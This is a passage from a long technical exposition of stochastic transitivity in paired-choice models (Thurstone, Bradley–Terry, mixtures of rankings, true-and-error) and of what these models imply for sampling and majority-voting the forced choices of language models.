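Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered a single observer who compares each pair of options many times and may not answer "equal". Researchers now sample forced choices from one language model in the same way. In his theory, each option produces a value in the observer that varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer picks whichever option has the higher value then.

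Thurstone assumed that these values are normally distributed. Let option a have mean μa and standard deviation σa, and let r be the correlation between the values of a and b. The observer picks a when the difference between the two values is above zero. That difference is itself normal, so

p(a,b) = Φ( (μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb² − 2rσaσb) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the difference.

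Thurstone's general model has more unknowns than paired choices can usually determine, so he described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In Case V, the simplest, every option has the same standard deviation. If the options are also independent, the denominator is the same for every pair, and p(a,b) depends only on μa − μb. Case V is then a Fechnerian model and satisfies strong transitivity. Yellott shows that the options need not be independent if every pair has the same correlation. One can then split each value into a part that all the options share and a part of its own, and the shared part cancels when the observer compares two options.

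Case V and Bradley–Terry differ only in F and give nearly the same predictions. If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.8, p(a,c) is 94.1% under Bradley–Terry and 95.4% under Case V. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, a researcher would need about 1,200 answers comparing a with c for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Yellott discusses a third model, published by the biologist Richard Dawkins in 1969. Each option has a threshold, and the animal's level of excitation varies. If the level passes only one threshold, the animal takes that option. If it passes both, the animal takes either with equal probability, and if it passes neither, the level is drawn again. When a beats b and b beats c, p(a,c) = 1 − 2p(b,a)p(c,b), which gives 92% here. All three models fitted Dawkins's large set of paired-choice data very well, so a close fit does little to establish which process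 produced the choices.

Luce's model is a Thurstone model with double exponential noise, as Holman and Marley showed in a proof that Yellott reproduces. Suppose each option a has an exponentially distributed waiting time with rate v(a), and we choose the option whose time runs out first. The probability that a comes first is v(a) divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's ratio form. The option with the shortest time also has the largest value of minus the logarithm of the time, which equals log v(a) plus double exponential noise with the same distribution for every option. Sampling a token from a language model's softmax is therefore equivalent to dividing each logit by the temperature, adding independent double exponential noise to each, and choosing the token with the largest result.

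Yellott also found an intuitive requirement that singles out double exponential noise. Suppose someone may take one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or from a table with k identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same at both tables. In Luce's model it is, because the copies multiply each drink's total weight by k. Yellott proves that among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only double exponential noise has this property. With normal noise, the chance of choosing the favorite drink increases with k.

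Luce's model gives a less sensible result if only the coffee is duplicated. With three equally liked drinks, adding a second identical cup of coffee raises the chance of choosing coffee from 1/3 to 1/2. As in the trip to Paris example, the model treats a near-copy as a wholly separate option.

### Unequal spreads and moderate transitivity

Case III of Thurstone's law drops the assumption that all the standard deviations are equal. With independent options, the formula becomes

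p(a,b) = Φ( (μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²) ).

Strong transitivity no longer holds. Let a, b and c have means 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then:

| Pair | Difference in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.5 | 3.002 | 0.57 |
| b over c | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.9998 |
| a over c | 1 | 3.002 | 0.63 |

Option a is better on average but erratic, so it often loses to b and c, which are both steady. Because b almost never loses to c, strong transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least 0.9998. Ranking by pairwise majority puts a first, while ranking by Borda score puts b first, at 0.72 against 0.60 for a.

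Moderate transitivity survives. Write d(a,b) for √(σa² + σb²). The formula then divides a utility gap by d(a,b), and the earlier argument about distances guarantees moderate transitivity for any such formula whose d obeys the detour rule. Here d(a,b) is at least σa, and d(b,c) is at least σc. Therefore

d(a,c) = √(σa² + σc²) ≤ σa + σc ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c),

so the direct route from a to c is never longer than the detour through b, and moderate transitivity follows.

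Correlations between the options do not spoil this proof. Let X be the value of a minus the value of b, and let Y be the value of b minus the value of c, so that X + Y is the value of a minus the value of c. The variance of a sum is

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2Cov(X,Y).

No correlation exceeds 1, so the covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of X + Y is therefore at most the square of the sum of the standard deviations. Taking square roots gives the detour rule again, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The only condition He and Natenzon add is that no two options are perfectly correlated, because perfect correlation would make some distance zero.

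A normal model can reproduce the Paris example if it includes correlations. Suppose all three trips have a standard deviation of 1, Paris and Rome have a mean of 0, and Paris plus a dollar has a mean of 0.02. The traveller's feelings about the two Paris trips rise and fall together, so their correlation is set to 0.99995, while Rome is independent of both. The traveller then picks Paris plus a dollar over plain Paris about 98% of the time, and over Rome about 50.6% of the time. Equal standard deviations therefore do not guarantee strong transitivity unless the correlations are also equal.

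The nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden introduced in 1978, relaxes Luce's model in a similar way. It sorts similar options into groups called nests. For pairs, He and Natenzon show that the model amounts to dividing the utility gap by a distance before applying the logistic function. The distance is between 0 and 1 for two options in the same nest and exactly 1 for two options in different nests. Any route between options in different nests includes at least one step of length 1, so the detour rule holds and nested logit satisfies moderate transitivity.

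In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later worked out how to estimate the separate standard deviations from data and gave a criterion for deciding between Case III and Case V. For n options, Case III has 2n − 2 free parameters, so with four options it has six, as many as there are pairs. It still cannot fit every pattern of choices. Bob's adviser, for example, satisfies only weak stochastic transitivity, so no set of means, standard deviations and correlations can reproduce the adviser's choices.

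### Independent utilities that run in a circle

Normality matters in these proofs, but it can largely be dropped when every option's value is a score plus independent noise from one common distribution. If the difference between two noise draws can take any value, p(a,b) increases with the difference in scores, and strong transitivity holds.

Suppose instead that each option's value has its own distribution, symmetric about its own center. The difference between two independent values is then symmetric about the difference in centers. If the values can also take any real value, the option with the higher center wins more than half of their comparisons, so weak transitivity holds.

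Moderate transitivity can fail, though. Let b always have the value 0. Let a usually have the value 1 and c usually have the value −1, but let each independently be 10 higher on a tenth of occasions and 10 lower on another tenth. Then a beats b with probability 0.9 and b beats c with probability 0.9, but a beats c with probability only 0.83, because either a drop in a or a rise in c can reverse their usual order. Adding a little normal noise to every value would let the values fall anywhere and barely change these probabilities. If the values themselves were normally distributed, their tails would be too thin to produce this failure.

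Without symmetry, even the ranking goes. Take three dice with three equally likely faces each:

- die A has 2, 4 and 9
- die B has 1, 6 and 8
- die C has 3, 5 and 7

A beats B in five of the nine equally likely pairs of faces, because the 2 and the 4 each beat the 1 and the 9 beats all three faces of B. B beats C in five, because the 6 beats the 3 and the 5, and the 8 beats all three faces of C. C beats A in five, because the 3 beats the 2, and the 5 and the 7 each beat the 2 and the 4. Each die beats the next with probability 5/9, so the majorities form a cycle, although the three rolls are independent and every die averages 5.

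In the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, three independent random quantities form a cycle in which each is more likely than not to exceed the next. Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described it in 1959 using the strength of randomly selected steel bars. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) restates it with investments. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A fund manager who wants the portfolio more likely to earn the larger sum should take A over B (2/3), B over C (2/3) and C over A (5/9). All three have an expected value of $3 million.

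If three options have independent values, the smallest of the three winning probabilities in a cycle cannot exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. The portfolios reach this limit if 0.618 replaces 2/3 in both A and C. A then beats B with probability 0.618, and B beats C with the same probability. C beats A when C pays $5 million, or when C pays $2 million and A pays $1 million, so its probability of winning is 0.382 + 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.618. All three probabilities in Jim's adviser's cycle are 2/3, which is above the limit, so her choices can only come from values that depend on one another, as when a chooser draws from several complete rankings.

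Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox as a guide to build eleven sets of three lotteries and asked people to choose between each pair. Circular choices, in which each lottery is picked once, were most common in a set where the first lottery paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, the second paid £10 for certain, and the third paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. For this set, 59% of participants made circular choices in the first round and 60% in the second. In the other ten sets the share ranged from 4% to 35%.

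Answering at random would give 25%, so most of these results are unremarkable. The 60% is different, and moderate transitivity explains why. Let a, b and c be in majority order, and let one person answer one question about each pair, independently. The probability that the answers run in a circle is

p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) + p(b,a) p(c,b) p(a,c).

The probability of a circle falls or stays level as p(a,c) rises. Under moderate transitivity it is therefore largest when p(a,c) equals q, the smaller of the other two probabilities. It then simplifies to q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. The same limit holds for a population of such people, however much their tastes differ. So no mix of people who each follow a Bradley–Terry or normal model would be expected to produce circles 60% of the time, provided they answer the three questions independently.

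The most common cycle, however, ran opposite to the one in the paradox, so the result does not show that people choose the likelier winner. People tended to prefer £10 for certain to the first lottery, the third lottery to £10, and the first lottery to the third. Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to find lotteries that produce cycles, but some other way of comparing the amounts must have caused the cycles.

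### What each model guarantees

In *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, Morrison (1963) relaxed the assumptions of Case V to obtain forty-two models, each of which represents every option by a probability distribution on a single scale. He then worked out which of nine testable conditions each model implies. Stochastic transitivity can fail in most of the models. Morrison recommended testing weak transitivity together with a triangular condition on the choice probabilities, rather than alone.

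He also warned that a high share of circular triples cannot refute any of the conditions unless the researcher can predict which options will produce the violations. If every choice is a coin toss, all three grades hold, yet 25% of triples are circular on average. A chooser that always gives the same answer on each pair can violate all three grades and still produce nearly the same share when the set is large. With an odd number n of options, at most (n + 1)/(4(n − 2)) of its triples can be circular, which is 50% for five options but only 26% for 101. Repeated answers on each pair would distinguish the two choosers, because only the coin-tosser would change its answers.

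The table lists the models from the most restrictive to the least:

| Model | What it guarantees | Can majorities form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (Luce's model for pairs) | Strong transitivity and the product rule | No |
| Thurstone, equal variances, independent or equally correlated | Strong transitivity | No |
| Any other Fechnerian model | Strong transitivity | No |
| Thurstone, unequal variances, independent | Moderate transitivity | No |
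| Thurstone, any variances and correlations | Moderate transitivity | No |
| Nested logit; elimination by aspects | Moderate transitivity | No |
| Independent values, each symmetric about its center and able to fall anywhere | Weak transitivity | No |
| Independent values with any distributions | None of the three grades | Yes |
| General random utility model | None of the three grades | Yes |
| Softmax over answer labels, with a separate prompt for each pair | None of the three grades | Yes |

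No normal or Bradley–Terry model can represent a majority cycle, but fitting one to cyclic choices still produces scores. Jim's adviser chose each meeting place in 30 of the 60 offers that included it, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three places the same score and a probability of 1/2 for every pair. These are the scores of a person who is indifferent between the three places, and they would be the same after a million offers per pair in the same proportions.

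## Choices drawn from several rankings

In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, Jim's adviser chooses between the alumni centre (a), the library (b) and the coffee shop (c) by picking the place nearer to where she is teaching that day. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, and the library is the next nearest place, so her ranking is abc, best first. On Wednesdays she teaches beside the library, and the coffee shop is closer than the alumni centre, so her ranking is bca. On Fridays she teaches across from the coffee shop, and her ranking is cab. She therefore isn't indifferent between the three places, even though their scores are equal.

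If Jim's offers fall evenly over the three days, she takes a over b on Mondays and Fridays, b over c on Mondays and Wednesdays, and c over a on Wednesdays and Fridays. So p(a,b) = p(b,c) = p(c,a) = 2/3. Every answer follows a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same kind of cycle among voters in 1785. Three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab produce two-to-one majorities for a over b, b over c and c over a.

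### A new ranking for every answer

The *mixture of rankings* generalises the adviser's behaviour. For each question the chooser draws a complete ranking of the options from a fixed probability distribution, then picks whichever of the two options stands higher. If w(r) is the probability of drawing ranking r, then

p(a,b) = Σ w(r), summed over every ranking r that puts a above b.

A chooser who draws the ranking abc half the time, acb 30% of the time and cba 20% of the time has p(a,b) = 0.8, p(b,c) = 0.5 and p(a,c) = 0.8. In this model the chooser never makes mistakes, so all the variation comes from which ranking is drawn.

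A *general random utility model* gives every option a random utility, with any joint distribution that rules out ties, and the chooser takes the option with the higher utility. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that this model and a mixture of rankings produce exactly the same choice probabilities for pairs. Each draw of utilities ranks the options, so w for a ranking is the total probability of the draws that produce it. Conversely, drawing a ranking of n options from a mixture and assigning utility n to the top option, n − 1 to the next and so on down to 1 gives a joint distribution of utilities without ties.

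The three dice that beat one another in a circle can be represented as a mixture of rankings. Their 27 equally likely rolls put the dice in the order BCA eight times, ABC, CAB and ACB five times each, and BAC and CBA twice each. Drawing a ranking with those weights and choosing the higher-ranked of two dice gives the same choice probabilities as rolling them and choosing the higher number. Every Thurstone model can also be written as a mixture, and so can Bradley–Terry, in which the ranking is the order in which exponential waiting times run out.

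### The triangle inequality

Take any ranking and three statements about it: a is above b, b is above c, and c is above a. They cannot all be true, because the first two put a above c. They cannot all be false either, since that would put b above a, c above b and a above c, a circle in the opposite direction. Every ranking therefore makes either one or two of the statements true. Averaging over the rankings gives

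1 ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2.

Because p(c,a) = 1 − p(a,c), the upper limit is equivalent to the *triangle inequality*,

p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1.

The lower limit on p(a,c) is the same inequality with a and c exchanged, which can be written as p(c,a) ≤ p(c,b) + p(b,a). This is called the triangle inequality because distances follow the same rule, where the direct distance from c to a is never greater than the distance through b.

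Bob's adviser, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, violates the triangle inequality because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which exceeds 1. Someone who ranks a above b 90% of the time and b above c 90% of the time must rank a above c at least 80% of the time, but he chooses a over c only 70% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that if either adviser's rationality is in doubt, it is that of Bob's adviser, even though his majority choices form a consistent ranking.

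The inequality also limits how lopsided a cycle can be. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the three winning probabilities add up to at most 2, so they cannot all exceed 2/3. Jim's adviser reaches that limit. Longer cycles can be much more lopsided. No ranking can satisfy all k comparisons around a cycle of k options, so the k probabilities add up to at most k − 1. Ten options reach this limit if each choice uses the ranking x₁ to x₁₀ rotated to a random starting point. Each option then beats the next 90% of the time, and x₁₀ beats x₁ equally often.

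Weak transitivity and the triangle inequality are independent of each other, as Wasson and colleagues show with two examples:

| p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Weak transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | holds (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | holds | fails (1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5) |

In the second row, every ranking the chooser draws has a above b and b above c. Each must then have a above c, so p(a,c) would have to be 1.

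Moderate transitivity, by contrast, implies the triangle inequality. If p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c), then p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) is at most the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c), which is at most 1. The expression is also at least 0, because p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2 and so add up to at least 1, while p(a,c) is at most 1.

### Why six options need more conditions

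With three options, a set of choice probabilities is a point in a cube whose axes are p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c). A chooser who always makes the same choice from each pair is at a corner. Six of the eight corners are rankings, and the other two are cycles. A mixture is a weighted average of the ranking corners, and all such averages together form a flat-faced solid called the *linear ordering polytope*. The triangle inequalities cut off a pyramid at each of the two cyclic corners, which leaves two thirds of the cube's volume, while weak transitivity leaves three quarters.

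*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, extends the comparison to more options. With five, mixtures of rankings fill 5% of the space of possible probabilities, weak transitivity holds in 11.7%, and the two overlap in 2.88%. Only about a quarter of the tables that satisfy weak transitivity could therefore come from a mixture, and a little over half of the mixtures satisfy weak transitivity. For five options, the idea of randomly drawn preferences rules out more than weak transitivity does, although the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had called it difficult to reject.

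With up to five options, some mixture of rankings reproduces the whole table exactly if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequalities. Any moderately transitive table of five options is therefore a mixture of rankings. This no longer holds at six options, as a small construction shows.

Let the options be b₁, b₂, b₃, a₁, a₂ and a₃, listed in that order. The chooser always takes a b over an a with a different number. In every other pair, it takes whichever comes first in the list 51% of the time. The majorities follow the list, and moderate transitivity and every triangle inequality hold. Suppose a mixture of rankings produced these choices, and one of its rankings had a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂. Every ranking in the mixture must have b₁ above a₂ and b₂ above a₁, so this one would have to place a₁ above itself. The same argument applies to any two of the numbers, so each ranking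 can put at most one a above the b with its own number. The probabilities of those three events can therefore add up to at most 1, but here each is 0.49 and they add up to 1.47. No mixture of rankings can produce these choices, even though one can produce the choices among any three of the options.

The full list of conditions has 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. A computer can test a particular table without this list by searching directly for weights on the rankings that reproduce the observed probabilities. For the seven moral principles that Wasson and colleagues compared, the search involves 21 probabilities and 5,040 rankings.

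A mixture of rankings constrains the size of the choice probabilities but not the direction of the majorities. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of strict majorities, however many cycles it contains, can arise from some collection of complete rankings. His construction uses two rankings for each pair of options. For a to beat b, one ranking starts with a, b and then lists the other options in some order, and the second lists those other options in reverse order and ends with a, b. Both rankings put a above b, and they cancel on every other pair. With five options this takes 20 rankings, and each majority is 11 to 9.

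### What a majority cycle is evidence for

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober conclude from Condorcet's case that researchers should stop using weak stochastic transitivity to test whether an individual's preferences are transitive. Failing this test may mean only that the person's preferences vary. The test also treats a choice probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. They propose testing the mixture of rankings instead, using the triangle inequalities for up to five options.

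Tversky's 1969 experiment is the classic demonstration of intransitive choice. He screened 18 volunteers for inconsistency, kept eight, and had each choose 20 times between every pair of five gambles. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found that chance could explain all but one of his violations of weak transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues later tested 18 people on three sets of five gambles, which produced 54 tables of choices. Of these, 34 satisfied both weak transitivity and the triangle inequalities that the mixture model requires. Among the rest, three violated weak transitivity significantly and two violated the mixture model. A test at the 5% level would give two or three false alarms in 54 tables by chance.

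The psychologist Michael Birnbaum accepts the argument against weak transitivity and thinks it goes further than its proponents take it. In a comment on their work, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), he imagines a person who answers all three questions in each of 100 blocks of trials. In one version, the person follows the rankings abc, bca and cab in about a third of the blocks each. In the other, the person takes a over b, b over c and c over a in 66 blocks and makes the reverse choices in the other 34, so the choices are never transitive within a block. The two versions have almost the same choice proportions, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. With weights of exactly 2/3 and 1/3 on the two circular patterns, the second version's proportions would match those of Jim's adviser.

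In later papers he added cases where the tests go wrong in other ways. The table gives the probabilities each one produces:

| What the person does | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Weak transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows abc, bca and cab equally often | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | holds |
| Follows one circle 2/3 of the time, its reverse 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | holds |
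| Follows one circle, its reverse and abc equally often | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | holds | holds |
| Always prefers abc, but slips on 10%, 10% and 30% of answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | holds | fails |

The third person is intransitive two thirds of the time but still satisfies even strong transitivity. The fourth appears in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) and has the same probabilities as Bob's adviser. So the adviser, whose rationality was in question, might have one fixed ranking and make more mistakes when comparing a with c. Those extra mistakes could come from the way that question is put, which would explain why the best and worst options are the hardest to compare.

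Birnbaum's alternative is the *true-and-error model*. It assumes that a person has one set of preferences throughout a short session, transitive or not, and may have a different set in another session. On each answer, the person independently makes a mistake with some probability e, which can differ between questions but is below 1/2. Asking the same question twice within a session separates the two sources of variation. Let q be the share of sessions in which the person truly prefers a. Then the probability of answering a both times is

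q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e²,

and the probability of giving two different answers is 2e(1 − e), whatever q is.

Suppose the person gives two different answers in 18% of sessions and chooses a in 66% of all answers. The 18% implies e = 0.1. The overall share of a is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, so the 66% then implies q = 0.7. If the person instead drew every answer independently, with the same 66% chance of a, the two answers would differ in 45% of sessions. For three questions, each asked twice, the model has eight possible sets of true preferences, two of them circular, and the analyst can test whether those two have probability zero.

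Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied the model to the lotteries that had produced circular choices in about 60% of participants. He estimated that 51% truly held the most common circular pattern, and 26 of the 100 participants gave it on both occasions. Three of the eleven sets showed clear evidence of intransitive preference. But the model fitted the most striking set worst. Participants had also ranked the lotteries between the two rounds, which may have altered their preferences. His 2021 experiment avoided this problem by asking 22 people each question twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of them showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least some of the time.

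The dispute is about whether a person's separate answers are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues put filler questions between the choices so they could treat each answer as an independent draw. Birnbaum's 2021 data fit that assumption poorly. Of the 22 people, 21 tended to change their answers more between sessions that were further apart, as they would if their preferences drifted slowly. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that an earlier set of his independence tests had unknown error rates and did not replicate within participants. Birnbaum answered that a result he had reported at p = 0.05 came out at 0.047 in their simulation.

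Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also object that some models with errors assume each person has a fixed preference and count all variation as error, so a person who splits nearly evenly between two options must be making mistakes almost half the time. This objection is weaker against the true-and-error model, which can explain an even split by preferences that change between sessions. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a reply to Birnbaum's reanalysis, notes that not everyone considers his model uniquely suited to testing transitivity, but calls it a logically coherent alternative.

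*Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* (Guo, 2018), a thesis from Regenwetter's own group, used data from three experiments to compare the two accounts of variation: fixed preferences with random error, and varying preferences without error. Guo found little evidence against transitivity. But decision rules that permit cycles also fitted the choices fairly well, as one would expect if Birnbaum is right that choice proportions often cannot distinguish transitive from intransitive preferences.

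### Different rankings with the same probabilities

Even if every answer comes from a ranking, the choice probabilities usually do not determine which rankings. Suppose one chooser draws abc half the time and cba half the time, while another draws all six rankings equally often. Then p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) are all 1/2 for both choosers. No number of independently asked pairwise questions can distinguish the first chooser, which has two firmly opposed views, from the second, which has none.

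Pairwise choice probabilities do not determine the weights on the rankings, because a ranking and its reverse cancel on every pair when they have equal weight. Taking equal weight from abc and its reverse cba and giving it in equal parts to acb and its reverse bca leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. With three options there are five free weights and only three probabilities, and with five options there are 119 weights and ten probabilities. Anyone who fits a mixture to pairwise choices alone, as Chawla and colleagues do for language models, needs a further assumption to settle on one set of rankings.

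The probabilities can still narrow the range. If p(a,b) = 0.8, p(b,c) = 0.7 and p(a,c) = 0.75, the ranking abc must have a weight of at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, because that is the smallest possible overlap between "a above b" and "b above c". Its weight can be at most 0.7, the probability that b ranks above c. The three probabilities don't determine the exact weight within that range.

At the edge of the polytope, the choice probabilities can determine the rankings and their weights uniquely. The three probabilities around Jim's adviser's cycle add up to 2, so every ranking she uses must satisfy two of the three comparisons. Only abc, bca and cab do, and each must have weight 1/3. This assumes that she always has a ranking. The person who alternates between two circles has the same choice probabilities but never has a ranking.

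### What separate calls to a language model reveal

A language model's answers from fresh contexts are independent, so the assumption that Birnbaum disputes for people holds by design. His other point, that independent answers carry no information beyond the pairwise probabilities, therefore applies in full.

Suppose a model has p(a,b) = p(b,c) = p(c,a) = 2/3 and a researcher asks the three questions in separate contexts. The answers form a circle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, whether the model behaves as if it draws a ranking for each answer or as if it switches between two circles. The presence or absence of a circle is therefore no evidence about whether each answer came from a ranking.

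Repeating a question in fresh contexts does not show whether a model's answers vary because its preference changes or because it makes errors. If the model picks a 66% of the time, two fresh contexts give different answers 45% of the time. Both figures are the same whether the model truly prefers a in 70% of contexts and has a 10% error rate, or always prefers a and has a 34% error rate. The true-and-error model can separate these cases only with two answers from the same context.

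Asking all three questions in one context could distinguish these explanations. If the model uses one ranking throughout a conversation, its three answers will never form a circle. If it uses one of the two circular patterns throughout, they always will. If it behaves as if it draws a new ranking for each question, they will form a circle a third of the time, as they do across separate contexts.

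Answers given in one context are not independent. After answering that a beats b and b beats c, a language model may choose a over c because that is consistent with its earlier answers, even if no ranking guided them. Asking the same question twice has the same problem, since the model can copy its first answer. This undermines the true-and-error model's assumption that errors are independent. Filler questions may make a person forget an earlier answer, but the answer stays in a language model's context. Asking for a complete ranking would not help either, because that format rules out cycles in advance.

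An experimenter could get around this by copying the context. The model first writes a short opening, such as a paragraph about what matters in choosing between the options. The experimenter then copies the conversation up to that point several times and asks one question in each copy, so the answers share an opening but each is generated without the others in context. Repeating the questions many times for each opening would give each one its own set of choice probabilities, and the experimenter could check whether each set forms a ranking and whether the rankings differ.

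The opening plays the same role as the adviser's classroom, which explains her choices once Jim knows the day of the week. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text may play this role without any prompting, and the experimenter can copy the context after the reasoning rather than after the opening. A one-token answer from a fixed prompt has no such text to copy, so a mixture of rankings is only a way of describing the label probabilities.

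## What majority voting over samples recovers

Majority voting doesn't require knowing why a model's answers vary. The builder takes K samples for the same pair of options and keeps whichever option the model picked more often. With enough samples, this gives the true majority for every pair that isn't exactly tied. The builder therefore recovers a ranking if the true majorities form one, but if they form a cycle, more samples only make the cycle more certain.

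### How voting amplifies a cycle

If the model picks a over b with probability p > 1/2 and the vote uses an odd number K of samples, two more samples can change the result only when the first K were decided by one vote. Two answers for b reverse a one-vote lead for a, and two answers for a reverse a one-vote lead for b. The second reversal is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the first, because it can happen in the same number of ways but has one more answer for a and one fewer for b. Each extra pair of samples therefore raises the chance that the vote picks a, and that chance approaches 1 as K grows.

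If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.6, then three single answers, one for each pair, form a cycle in either direction with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. A majority of 25 samples picks the true winner of a pair with probability 0.846, so three majorities form a cycle with probability 0.846³ + 0.154³, or about 0.61.

Now let p(a,b) = 0.8, p(b,c) = 0.8 and p(a,c) = 0.9, which is a ranking. Single answers form a circle 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 10% of the time, and voting removes nearly all of these circles. The last column of the table has a ranking too, but every probability in it is only 0.52:

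| Samples per pair | Cycle, all at 0.6 | Ranking at 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | Ranking, all at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 35% | 1.1% | 25% |
| 25 | 61% | under 0.001% | 24% |
| 101 | 94% | under 0.001% | 23% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.001% | 9% |

With one sample per pair, the true cycle and the weak ranking produce circles at similar rates, 28% and 25%. As each vote includes more samples, the rate rises for the cycle and falls for the ranking. A builder who has many samples can therefore tell them apart by comparing the rate for small and large votes.

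Majority voting over K samples produces new choice probabilities that are an increasing function of the original ones, with 1/2 staying at 1/2. Voting therefore never changes which grades of stochastic transitivity hold, but it can break the triangle inequality. If Jim takes the majority of three answers from his adviser on each pair, the three probabilities around her cycle each rise from 2/3 to 20/27. Their sum is then 2.22, which exceeds the limit of 2. The voted choices therefore no longer fit any distribution over rankings, even though each individual answer was drawn from a ranking.

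Most uses of voting concern questions with a correct answer. In self-consistency, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the model writes several independent chains of reasoning and the most frequent final answer wins. With 40 chains, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Adding chains cannot improve accuracy on every question, although the guide states that accuracy rises steadily with their number. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer falls to zero as samples accumulate.

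A correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates the most tempting wrong answer from all the others. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, gives the tempting one 20% of the time, and scatters the remaining 50% across many others. A vote over many samples picks the correct answer. In a forced choice between two options there is only one wrong answer, so a correct answer that the model gives 30% of the time loses.

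### How many samples a ranking needs

Let p(a,b) = 1/2 + m be the probability that the model chooses a over b in one sample, where m > 0 is the margin. A majority vote over K independent samples can fail to choose a only if the observed share of a falls at least m below p(a,b). By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−2Km²).

A ranking of n options depends on N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one vote fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound. If every margin is at least m, the probability of any failure is therefore at most N exp(−2Km²). To keep it below a chosen level δ, the builder needs

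K ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2m²).

For ten options there are 45 pairs. With margins of at least 0.1 and a 5% risk of any error, the bound gives K ≥ ln(900)/0.02, which is 341 samples per pair, or 15,345 answers in all. Halving the margin to 0.05 quadruples the requirement to 1,361 per pair. The number of options has much less effect on the samples needed per pair, because it enters the bound through a logarithm. With 500 options, 737 samples per pair are enough, but there are 124,750 pairs, so the total is about 92 million answers. The bound overstates the number of samples needed. An exact calculation for ten options, with every winning probability at 0.6, gives about 230 per pair.

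Near-ties are the main obstacle. A pair at 0.51 would need about 34,000 samples, and no number of samples can resolve an exact tie. The builder does not know the smallest margin in advance, so they cannot tell whether 341 samples are enough. Statistical tests of transitivity have had the same difficulty. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that the theory behind earlier tests assumes that no choice probability equals 1/2.

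One option is to leave close pairs undecided. With 341 samples for each of the 45 pairs, all the observed shares lie within about 0.105 of their true values with 95% confidence. This is enough to settle the majority for a pair observed at 62%, but not for one at 55%. If every link of an observed cycle is settled, the true majorities also form a cycle, with the same confidence. If any link is unsettled, the true majorities may still form a ranking.

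Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested a similar rule on questions with correct answers. They accepted an answer only if a minimum number of votes agreed, and otherwise recorded no consensus. When 50 instances of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered multiplication problems without showing their work, the strictest thresholds raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 0.61 to 0.88, but fewer questions got an answer. Applied to preferences, the rule gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs of options unranked.

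### Few cycles are weak evidence of a preference

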